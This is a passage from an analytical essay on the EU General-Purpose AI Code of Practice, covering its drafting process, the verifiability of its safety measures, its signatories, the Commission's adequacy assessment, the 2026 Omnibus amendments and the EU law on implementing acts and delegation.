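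A Commission spokesperson quoted in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had used the same channels and had an equal chance to contribute. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the workshops.

Article 56(3) offers a better defence. It allows the AI Office to invite model providers "to participate" in drawing up a code, while other groups "may support" the process. Peukert relies on this difference and adds that only providers carry the duties and can sign the Code, that they know best how the technology works, and that the chairs were free to meet anyone else who asked. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Act didn't require including civil society at all.

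The article shows that separate workshops were lawful, but not why other groups had to wait until March for theirs. The argument from providers' knowledge is also stronger for some questions than for others. Providers are the obvious people to ask whether a proposed evaluation can be run in the time before a release, but they have no special claim to decide which harms the law should cover.

The evidence that companies' access to the workshops changed the text is at best suggestive. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that large-scale illegal discrimination become an optional risk. The third draft made that change. But the companies had sent those papers to member-state governments, a route to influence that would have stayed open even if the AI Office had cancelled every workshop. The US government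 also wrote to the Commission to object to the Code.

In June 2025, during the last months of drafting and while no new draft was public, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* of giving a few leading US companies privileged access. Late access is more valuable than early access because other participants no longer have a chance to respond.

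There are good reasons to keep some form of provider workshop. Companies will describe the limits of their testing more frankly when competitors and journalists aren't listening, and without workshops they would probably lobby officials in private. But the workshops fail when other participants can't tell what the companies asked for, because they will suspect that every concession was a favour.

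### What to publish

Publishing the drafts was the clearest strength of the process. Anyone could compare the three drafts, and the third included a summary of the changes to the safety section. Because the drafts were public, Corporate Europe Observatory could trace the treatment of discrimination from one to the next.

The discussions behind the drafts are much harder to follow. The AI Office promised to give all participants minutes of the provider workshops, and the Commission repeated in December 2024 that the minutes "will be shared". Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said in April 2025 that participants hadn't received them. The chairs signed a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

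Some confidentiality is justified. A company won't describe a weakness in its security controls if the description will appear online, and drafters need to be able to try out an idea and drop it. But secrecy also hurts the AI Office, which can't easily disprove an accusation of favouritism without a record of who asked for what. Publishing a short reason for each important change, rather than a transcript, would remedy this by letting outsiders judge the argument without knowing who made it.

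Standards bodies face the same criticism. The Ombudswoman's inquiry into AI standards began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

### Why governments had so little influence

Although the idea of a code probably came from three member states, governments played a minor part in writing this one. The call had promised them "close involvement", but the bodies through which they could take part barely existed. The AI Board's steering group on general-purpose AI first met on 27 November 2024, two weeks after the first draft appeared and a day before written comments were due. The group could advise the chairs but had no power over the text.

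National authorities had no influence, probably because none was operational under the Act before the drafting ended. They won't enforce the rules on the models themselves, but when they supervise products built on those models, they will depend on information the Code requires developers to provide.

The European Parliament, which Article 56 doesn't mention, probably had more opportunity to give its views. The chairs consulted its members in every round. In a letter reported by ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), some MEPs called the drafts' narrowing of the Act a "dangerous, undemocratic move". After publication, the Parliament's lead members on the file were more positive and described the Code as a compromise that kept the core protections.

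### Who answers for the text

In Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), Martin Ebers objects that no legal rules governed the drafting. An EU regulation, number 1025/2012, sets out how Europe makes its harmonised standards. The Code had only Article 56. EU judges treat harmonised standards as part of EU law, and Ebers expects them to treat the Code in the same way. On his view, it therefore needed a proper legal procedure, and what it got was a rushed, top-down exercise with about 1,000 stakeholders, led by academics who often had no legal training. (He also argued that the third draft went beyond the Act, which is a separate question.)

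Some criticism of the drafting process is overstated. The chairs had met representatives of the Parliament and the member states by December 2024, although Ebers wrote that the drafting went ahead without input from the Parliament or oversight by member states. The process also had a structure, since the call set out stages, admission criteria and a way of choosing chairs.

His main point still holds after these corrections. The AI Office had written the rules in the call and could depart from them. It did so when it left the coordinating post empty and, if Corporate Europe Observatory's sources are right, again when it didn't circulate the minutes. A participant who felt wronged had no obvious way to enforce either promise. A regulation on procedure would have given participants a stronger basis for complaint, but it would have taken time that the AI Office didn't have.

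Peukert examines who was responsible for the final Code. The chairs, the model providers, and the AI Office with the rest of the Commission all shaped it. The chairs wrote the text, the providers decided whether to sign it, and the AI Office and the AI Board judged whether it was adequate. Nobody controlled all three steps, and none involved a formal vote. Peukert infers that the text published on 10 July already respected everyone's red lines, because the signing and assessment took only three more weeks. If he is right, the decisive bargaining took place before publication and left no public record.

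As a co-chair, Peukert knows the process from the inside, but he is also judging work he helped to lead, and the confidentiality declaration binds him too. His defence of the provider workshops therefore deserves some caution. His criticism of the lack of accountability is more persuasive because it reflects badly on that work.

A dispute over energy data shows the problem. The Act requires providers to keep information on the energy they use to develop a model, and a member of the European Parliament complained that the Code contains exemptions. The European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry in February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*). The inquiry is directed at the Commission, which found the Code adequate but didn't write it. The experts who wrote it hold no public office, and their mandate has ended.

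Some of this resulted from drafting the Code quickly, and the AI Office evidently thought the trade-off worthwhile. The European Commission announced the same method for its next code, on labelling AI-generated content, with appointed chairs, two working groups and about ten months of drafting from October 2025. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) judged the Code's process a useful model for other countries, but urged the AI Office and the drafters to publish a report on its lessons, including how to keep an open consultation from becoming overcrowded and which meetings should be closed.

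### A checklist for a second drafting round

- Publish the procedure as a formal Commission decision before inviting anyone, and say who can change it and who hears complaints.
- Appoint a coordinating chair, or plan separate codes from the beginning and publish each one when it is ready.
- Put a lawyer and someone with experience of technical standards on every drafting team.
- Apply the chairs' independence test to contractors who summarise submissions.
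- Bring in member states and national authorities before the first draft.
- Keep the provider workshops, but give civil society and downstream companies their own in every round.
- Circulate minutes before the comment period closes.
- Publish the list of participating organisations and a short reason for each major change between drafts.
- Release a near-final draft for comment, so that the last changes don't appear only in the finished text.
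- Name the public official who will answer for the text after the drafters have gone.

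## Writing measures that can be checked

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. They had to turn the Act's duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks into instructions that a company could follow and an official could check. The chapter has ten commitments, a glossary and four appendices.

A commitment states an aim in a sentence or two, and the measures under it list what a signatory will do. Most measures have the signatory send a document to the AI Office or keep a record in case the Office asks for it. An official can then check whether the signatory's plan meets the measure and whether the signatory follows the plan.

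### From the duty to a document

Article 55 of the Act does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation. Under Commitment 4 of the Code, signatories decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable and go ahead only if they are. Measure 4.1 requires them to define and justify the criteria for that decision. Signatories record the criteria in a policy document and the decision on each model in a report, and send both to the AI Office.

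The policy document is the Safety and Security Framework, which covers all of a signatory's models. It describes how the company will find, measure and limit systemic risks, when it will run quick tests during development, and which safeguards each level of risk will require. The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of the Framework within five business days of approving it. Once it has a model on the market, the company must review the Framework at least every 12 months and record any failure to follow it, with the reasons.

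Each model then goes through a full assessment before release, starting with a list of its systemic risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also consider other risks, such as those to privacy or democratic processes, and work out which are systemic. For each systemic risk, it writes scenarios showing how the harm could happen.

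The analysis combines outside information, tests of the model and a study of the paths from the model's abilities to the harm. It ends in an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is, which may be a number or just a word such as "moderate". The requirements for the tests are stricter. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and other researchers must be able to reproduce the results. The appendix on evaluations gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests. If the developer in the earlier example had signed the Code, it would struggle to defend its reliance on a virology exam under these terms.

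If the company finds the risks unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. If it finds them acceptable, it must explain why in a Model Report. The report must also state the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, describe the safeguards and their limits, and give all relevant test results. For each relevant test, it must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs, so that an official can see, for instance, whether the model failed a task or refused to attempt it.

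The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. No measure requires the Office's approval before release, so the company decides whether to release the model and the Office reviews that decision afterwards.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

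The measure on serious incidents is among the most exact in the chapter. Its deadlines start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
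| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The initial report covers seven items, including the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. While the incident is unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report, with a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved.

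Checking these deadlines is mostly arithmetic. If a company learned on 3 March that attackers had stolen its model's weights and reported the theft on 12 March, it was four days late. An inspector can establish this from the two dates without making any judgment about AI safety.

It is harder to establish when a company became aware of an incident, and a company that avoids looking for incidents gains time. Samwald and colleagues partly closed this gap by also starting the reporting period when a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved, and by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. An inspector can check whether the company ran those searches, but must use judgement to decide whether it should have connected a power cut to its model a week earlier, or whether circumstances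 were "exceptional" enough to excuse a late report.

### Measures that depend on judgement

Many of the other measures depend on the word "appropriate". The glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best. Companies therefore help set the standard that each of them must meet. If they all cut back on testing, that standard could fall.

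Some measures, including those on evaluation, guard against this by requiring at least the "state of the art". The glossary defines the term as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. Academics and government institutes can advance the state of the art without the companies' consent.

The security measures are less open-ended. Signatories must protect unreleased weights against several kinds of attacker. The glossary describes one kind as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. The appendix lists specific controls, such as 256-bit encryption, but a company may replace them with others that achieve the same objective. This is close to the middle level of detail that Schuett and colleagues recommended for security.

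| Measure | What an inspector could establish | What would remain a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Whether the company uses the listed controls or has justified a substitute | Whether the substitute protects the weights as well |
| Evaluations | How long they took, who ran them and how | Whether more skilful testers would have found more |
| Risk tiers | Whether they are measurable and the model is still below at least one | Whether they are set at the right level |
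| Safety mitigations | Which ones the company uses and how they performed in tests | Whether they are "sufficiently robust" |

Open wording also makes companies hard to compare. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes this problem for biological risk. Companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so an official with two reports can't easily tell which model is more dangerous. Companies have also concentrated on testing the standard public version of a model, and have tested the versions they offer through trusted-access programmes less consistently.

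Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, focuses more on the decisions behind the results, such as what a company counts as a conclusive test and when it stops testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Signatories must already keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request, so her claim that nothing compels companies to disclose such decisions is too strong in their case. But each company can describe its decisions in its own terms, so a shared taxonomy would make them easier to compare.

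### A worked example

Suppose a developer has to assess whether its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It assembles 200 laboratory troubleshooting tasks and specifies in its Framework that a model reaches a risk tier if it solves at least half of them. A model that reaches the tier needs stronger safeguards before release.

With its safeguards removed, the new model solves 88 of the 200 tasks, or 44 percent. Because the tasks are only a sample of the problems an amateur might face, the result has a margin of error. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, this margin is 1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 200), or about 7 percentage points, so the model's success rate on such tasks could plausibly be from 37 to 51 percent.

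The score is below the tier, but Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin. The developer must take into account the limits of its tests, including how accurate similar assessments have been, as well as later improvements in the model and possible failures of its safeguards. The developer chooses the size of the margin, which must be "appropriate". Suppose outside evaluators had tested the developer's previous model and got a score 6 points higher than its own staff did, because they were better at elicitation.

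| Safety margin | Basis | The model must score below | Result at 44 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | A round number | 45 percent | Tier not reached |
| 7 points | Sampling error | 43 percent | Treated as reaching the tier |
| 13 points | Sampling error plus the earlier 6-point gap | 37 percent | Treated as reaching the tier |

The same test result leads to opposite decisions depending on the margin. The text requires some margin, and an inspector would have a good argument against 5 points, which is smaller than the company's last error. Whether 7 points is enough is unclear from the text. Lengthening the test to 800 tasks would, at the same score, reduce the sampling error to about 3.4 points, but it wouldn't reduce the elicitation gap, which doesn't depend on the number of tasks.

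A model that reaches the tier can still be released. The developer adds the safeguards that its Framework requires at that tier, tests them and decides again. Suppose testers try 400 times to get past the new filters and succeed 12 times, a rate of 3 percent. The developer may consider that "sufficiently robust". But if each attempt independently had a 3 percent chance of success, a user who tried 50 times would have a 78 percent chance of getting through at least once. Whether 3 percent is low enough depends on how quickly the developer would notice and block that user, and on how much help a single success would provide.

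The developer's choice of 50 percent matters more than the size of the margin. If it had set the tier at 70 percent, the model would have stayed below it with any of the three margins, and the tier would still have been measurable, based on capability and not yet reached. An inspector could challenge the developer's required explanation of why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. If the developer claimed that amateurs become dangerous only with a model that scores 70 percent, the inspector could ask for evidence. But the chapter gives no figure for how much risk is too much, so the developer is the first to decide.

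### What changed during drafting

In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs said they had focused on streamlining the structure, clarifying and simplifying the text, and adding essential details. They then cut the safety section from 61 pages in the third draft to 40 in the final text.

They also dropped key performance indicators, although Article 56 of the Act, as first adopted, called for codes to contain them "as appropriate". An indicator might have been the share of incident reports a company filed on time, or the number of days outside evaluators had with a model. Such figures would have let the AI Office compare companies quickly. They could also have encouraged box-ticking, since a company that has to report how many tests it ran can run a lot of easy ones. The loss is probably small for elicitation, where it isn't clear what to count, but indicators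 would have been useful for deadlines and evaluator access, which are easy to measure.

The drafters also revised the list of risks. The third draft made large-scale illegal discrimination optional. In the final text, non-discrimination is one of several examples that signatories must draw on when they list possible risks, but it isn't one of the four compulsory systemic risks. An inspector could therefore check that a company had considered discrimination, but would find it much harder to show that the company was wrong to leave it out.

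The rule on external evaluators was controversial, partly because critics doubted that the Act supported it. The final version requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model before release, in addition to the company's own staff. A company can skip external testing if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through it or was on the market before the Code came out. It can also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint anyone suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

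An inspector can check whether the company's call for evaluators took place and how long it stayed open. It is harder to tell whether the company turned down qualified applicants, or whether the evaluators it chose had "adequate" access and time.

After release, signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office's first formal requests for information, in August 2026, covered external evaluations and monitoring of models after release.

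### How the measures compare with existing practice

Some developers had written safety policies before the Code required them. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one by November 2025. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, noted that these policies resemble the Framework in Commitment 1. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the content of the chapter went far beyond current industry practice.

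In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and four colleagues from SaferAI measured how much developers had promised by scoring 12 companies' published policies against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each score with quotations and reasons.

The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic had the highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, which suggests that most could have promised much more without inventing anything. The gap between the median and this combined best score was widest in governance, at 20 and 75 percent. It was narrowest in risk analysis, at 17 and 39 percent, perhaps because the methods are still immature.

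Stelling and colleagues didn't score the companies against the Code, but several of the practices they found missing are ones that signatories now have to adopt:

- Most companies scored close to zero on finding previously unknown risks. The Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.
- Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The Code requires measurable tiers for the four compulsory risks, though the company sets them.
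- Some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. The Code requires a changelog that explains how and why a Framework has changed.
- Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Commitment 8 covers both.

These scores measure what companies promised publicly, not whether they kept their promises, and signatories may show the AI Office more than they publish. Scoring also involved subjective judgement, and the benchmark came from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the six researchers. A low score suggests that a company's public commitments fell well short of the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the company's models were unsafe or that it breached the Code.

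AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would push companies towards safer practices. One way to test this would be to score the same companies again on the same 65 criteria, although they could improve on paper without changing their conduct. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights.

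### Who inside the company is responsible

Commitment 8 covers governance, where Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define four responsibilities and assign them to suitable people or bodies. It also offers a model arrangement, and a signatory that follows it, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
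|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising the company's management of systemic risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and keeping watch on their work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products |
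| Assurance | Telling the board or another independent body whether the system is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

The arrangement makes the executives who run research and products responsible for managing the risks their work creates, and has people without a stake in that work check on them. Smaller companies can use a simpler version. Measure 8.2 requires companies to give everyone involved enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture" in which, for example, employees can challenge decisions and don't suffer for reporting a risk to the authorities.

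An inspector can check much of Measure 8.1 with an organisation chart and a few job descriptions. If the chief risk officer also runs product development, the company can't rely on the presumption of compliance and has to show that its own arrangement is clear enough. These documents won't show whether the chief risk officer has any influence. None of the four responsibilities includes the power to stop a release, and a company could fill every post without changing any of its decisions.

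The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needs clarification. It uses the methods lawyers use to interpret EU legislation, which consider the ordinary meaning of the words, their relation to the surrounding text and other laws, and their purpose. It also draws on general principles of EU law, such as proportionality. The recommendations set priorities for all three measures, but the detailed checklist covers only Measure 8.1.

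Governance is a sensible subject for a checklist because other industries have decades of experience with risk committees and internal auditors, and because a company's reporting lines change more slowly than the best way to test a model. A checklist for elicitation might be out of date within months.

The legal weight of the checklist is less clear. Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance, but the report may not count as such guidance, even though it came from the Commission department to which the AI Office belongs. A signatory that organises itself differently may still comply with Measure 8.1, though it would be wise to record why its arrangement works just as well. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories, set up to help them apply the Code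 consistently. Companies could ask there how closely they are expected to follow the checklist.

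## Giving an expert text legal effect

The Code had no legal force when the 13 experts delivered it on 10 July 2025, and they had no power to give it any. It still needed companies to sign it and a public body to accept it as a way of complying with the AI Act. About three weeks later, 26 companies had signed, and the European Commission and the AI Board had assessed the text as adequate.

The Act as first adopted also gave the Commission two stronger powers. It could approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, or impose common rules of its own if a code failed. The Omnibus of July 2026 removed the power to approve codes but kept the power to impose common rules.

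### Who signed

Signing the GPAI Code of Practice is a statement of intent. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) asked for a form signed by someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. By 4 August 2025, the Commission had listed 26 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, and some very small firms.

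A company can sign some chapters and not others. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. According to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, the company thought the Code would hold back innovation and accused Europe of taking the wrong approach to AI.

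The European Commission listed 28 signatories besides xAI in April 2026, but only 21 by September. Eight names had gone and one was new, and the Commission gave no explanation alongside the list. None of the eight was a well-known model developer, and every large company that signed in 2025 was still listed. Meta and the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were still missing.

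The number of signatories is a poor measure of support for the safety rules. Most signatories don't develop models with systemic risk, so their signatures normally cover only the chapters on transparency and copyright. The signatures that matter for safety are those of the few frontier companies, and the leading US developers other than Meta have signed.

### Why a company would sign

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains how the AI Office intends to treat companies that sign and companies that don't.

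| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| How it shows compliance | By following the Code | By other adequate means, which it must report to the AI Office |
| What it has to explain | How it carries out the Code's measures | How its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code |
| What the Commission concentrates on | Whether it keeps to the Code | Whether it complies with the Act, possibly with more requests for information and for access to its models |
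| Treatment in the first year | The AI Office would treat incomplete implementation as good faith | No such promise |

The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

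Meta refused to sign the Code and kept its access to the EU market, so signing isn't compulsory. But the Code still affects companies that don't sign it. If Meta develops a model with systemic risk, the AI Office will expect it to explain how its measures satisfy the Act, and the suggested way to do this is to compare them with the Code.

Signing also has a drawback, because it replaces a vague duty with specific commitments. Article 55 of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A non-signatory that took nine days to report a theft of model weights could argue that the delay was reasonable, but a signatory would have missed the Code's five-day deadline. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but it would then have to prove its compliance as Meta must.

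Meta probably refused to sign because it objected to this particular Code rather than to such codes in general. It later signed the Commission's second AI code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had joined by the end of July 2026 (European Commission, 2026).

### The adequacy assessment

Signing the Code would have been of little use if the Commission had then rejected it. Article 56, as first adopted, required the AI Office and the AI Board to assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and to publish the result. They did so on 1 August 2025, the day before those duties began to apply.

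MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* summarises the Commission's opinion, which assessed each chapter. The Commission found that the form for documenting models would give regulators and downstream firms consistent information, that the copyright chapter supported the duty to have a copyright policy, and that the safety chapter gave adequate guidance on assessing, reducing and documenting systemic risks. It also accepted the lack of key performance indicators, given the early stage and the companies' differing capacities, but encouraged participants to consider developing some later.

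The Commission could assess only the text of the Code, because no company had yet applied it. It could check whether there was a measure for each duty, but not whether the measures reduced any risk. It was also judging work that its own AI Office had organised and advised on. The Board's separate assessment was a partial safeguard, because the Board represents the member states.

The Omnibus changed who assesses codes. Under the new Article 56(6), in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the Commission makes the assessment and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, which means it must consider the opinion seriously but can depart from it. The Commission must also keep monitoring whether codes achieve their objectives, so a code whose text was adequate in 2025 could still fail a later review.

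### Why this is weaker than a presumption of conformity

Following the Code does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the Act. The preamble to the Omnibus states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Many summaries claim otherwise, including MediaLaws, and Martin Ebers made the same mistake when he criticised the third draft in Verfassungsblog.

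The mistake is easy to make because Articles 53 and 55 cover codes and standards in consecutive sentences. The first sentence lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. The second gives the presumption of conformity to providers that comply with such a standard.

Suppose a company carries out every measure in the safety chapter, but its tests miss a weakness that criminals later use in a large cyberattack. If the company had followed a harmonised standard covering the duty to assess systemic risks, it would be presumed to have complied with that duty, and the Commission would have to rebut the presumption. Adherence to the Code is evidence in the company's favour, but the Commission can weigh it against other evidence and still decide that the company failed to assess a possible systemic risk.

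The difference may be small in practice for a company that has plainly kept to the Code, because the Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories do so and would struggle to justify fining one that had. But many of the measures require whatever is "appropriate", so it will often be unclear whether a signatory has kept to the Code. In such a case, a company that expects the protection of a presumption could be badly surprised.

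### The approval that never came

Articles 53 and 55 require providers that don't adhere to an "approved" code to show compliance in another way. As first adopted, the Act didn't make clear what counted as approval. Article 56(6) provided for an adequacy assessment and, separately, allowed the Commission to "approve" a code by implementing act and give it general validity. Ebers assumed that the Code would have no effect without the implementing act. In its July 2025 guidelines, however, the Commission treated a positive adequacy assessment as enough.

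The Act also did not specify what general validity would add. It might have made the Code the only accepted way to comply, which would have subjected Meta to the Code's measures. Or it might have endorsed the Code more formally while still allowing other ways to comply. The Commission never used the power, so neither reading was tested.

The Omnibus settled the matter by deleting the power. EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of laws, lists it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later. The legislators reasoned that a code with limited legal effect doesn't need approval by implementing act. They added in the preamble that providers should be able to rely on any code assessed as adequate. (The preamble cites Article 54(2) on this point, which is about companies' representatives in the EU. It presumably means Article 55(2).)

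Removing the power made the Code's status clearer but took away the most direct way to extend the Code to companies that refuse to sign. Member states also lost influence, because a committee of their representatives would have had to vote on the implementing act.

### Common rules if a code fails

The Commission can still impose common rules for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Omnibus didn't amend this power, which is in Article 56(9), and the provision on implementing acts still appears in an unofficial copy of the amended *Article 56*. The Act allows common rules if a code was not finished by 2 August 2025 or if the code is found inadequate. The first situation is no longer possible, and the Act sets no date for a finding of inadequacy.

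The Commission therefore can't make the Code binding while it considers the Code adequate. To hold Meta to the same measures as OpenAI, it would first have to declare that the Code OpenAI relies on is inadequate. This protects signatories, who can expect the Code to last as long as it works, but it also means that a successful code will never bind companies that don't sign it.

The Act gives the Commission a similar power to adopt "common specifications" in place of a harmonised standard, and these do give a presumption of conformity. But the Commission can normally adopt them only after it has requested a standard and failed to get a usable one. It is putting off requesting standards for general-purpose models, so it can't adopt common specifications for them either.

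For the labelling code, the Omnibus likewise removed the power of approval and kept the back-up.

### How member states vote on an implementing act

Common rules would have to go through the examination procedure, the stricter of the two standard procedures in Regulation 182/2011, which governs comitology. The procedure has these steps:

1. The Commission sends its draft to a committee with one representative from each member state. A Commission official chairs the committee and has no vote.
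2. The committee normally meets at least 14 days later. Members can suggest changes, and the chair decides whether to amend the draft.
3. The committee votes by qualified majority, which needs 55 percent of the member states (15 of 27) representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.
4. The Commission acts on the result, as the table shows.

| Committee's vote | What follows |
|---|---|
| Qualified majority in favour | The Commission must adopt the act |
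| Qualified majority against | The Commission may not adopt it. It can bring an amended draft to the committee within two months, or take the original to an appeal committee within one month |
| Neither | The committee has given "no opinion". The Commission may normally adopt the act, amend it or drop it |

Suppose the Commission proposes common rules on model evaluations, and 16 states with 60 percent of the population vote in favour. That is more than the 15 states required but less than the required 65 percent of the population, so there is no qualified majority in favour. There is also no qualified majority against, because the other 11 states have only 40 percent of the population. The result is "no opinion", as it would be if those 11 states had abstained.

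The Commission could then usually adopt the rules despite lacking the votes. Two of the three exceptions would not apply here. One requires a simple majority of all members, at least 14 states, to oppose the draft, which can't happen when 16 support it. The other applies only if the underlying law forbids adoption without an opinion, and the AI Act doesn't.

The remaining exception covers certain subjects, including taxation, financial services and the protection of human health or safety. If the draft falls under one of them, the Commission can't adopt it after a vote of no opinion. It has to amend the draft or take it to the appeal committee, to which member states usually send more senior representatives. The same majorities apply there, but the Commission may adopt the act if the appeal committee gives no opinion. If the 16 states voted the same way again, the Commission could adopt the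 act, perhaps two or three months later than planned.

This happened in 2023 with glyphosate, a weedkiller. Neither committee reached a qualified majority for or against renewing its approval, and the Commission renewed it for ten years.

Rules on systemic risk may not count as protecting human health or safety. The AI Act is a law on the internal market, but its stated aims include protecting health and safety, and the first risk the Code requires providers to address is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. A cautious Commission would go to the appeal committee, because a provider could ask a court to annul rules adopted by the wrong procedure. Common rules on copyright policies wouldn't raise this question.

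The Parliament and the Council can each object that a draft exceeds the Commission's implementing powers. The Commission must then review the draft but may keep it unchanged.

### How much power the EU can hand over

EU law limits the powers that institutions can delegate to outside bodies. The leading case is *Meroni*, from 1958. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme that evened out the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment under the scheme, and the Court of Justice annulled it. The court held that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it can supervise, because delegating wide discretion to make policy would shift responsibility away from the institution that held it under the treaties.

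The Court was more permissive in 2014, when it rejected the United Kingdom's challenge to the European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA) power to ban short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. It did so because the legislation set the conditions for using the power, made the bans temporary and let judges review ESMA's decisions. ESMA was also an EU body created by the legislature, unlike the private bodies in *Meroni*.

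A *Meroni* challenge to the Code would probably fail, because the experts who drafted it couldn't bind anyone. Companies chose to sign, and the Commission and the Board decided whether the text was adequate. But the drafters made the kind of choices that worried the judges in 1958, such as which four risks every signatory must assess. The Code's legal defence depends on the Commission having examined those choices itself. The Commission had only three weeks with the finished text, although AI Office lawyers had advised the drafters throughout.

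The cases would matter more if the Commission turned the Code into common rules. The Commission would then be using its own power, so *Meroni* would be less of a problem, but the limits on implementing acts would apply. As Ebers notes, the Court has repeatedly held that such acts "may neither amend nor supplement" the law they implement. Every common rule would therefore need a basis in the Act's own duties, whereas a measure in a voluntary code can be somewhat more ambitious.

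### Can a court review the Code?

The Court of Justice has accepted that a text written by a private body can become part of EU law. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) concerned a building in Dublin whose floors cracked because the crushed stone beneath them contained pyrite, a mineral that swells. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the European standard for such stone. It agreed because the Commission had requested the standard, supervised its drafting and given it legal effect by publishing a reference to it.

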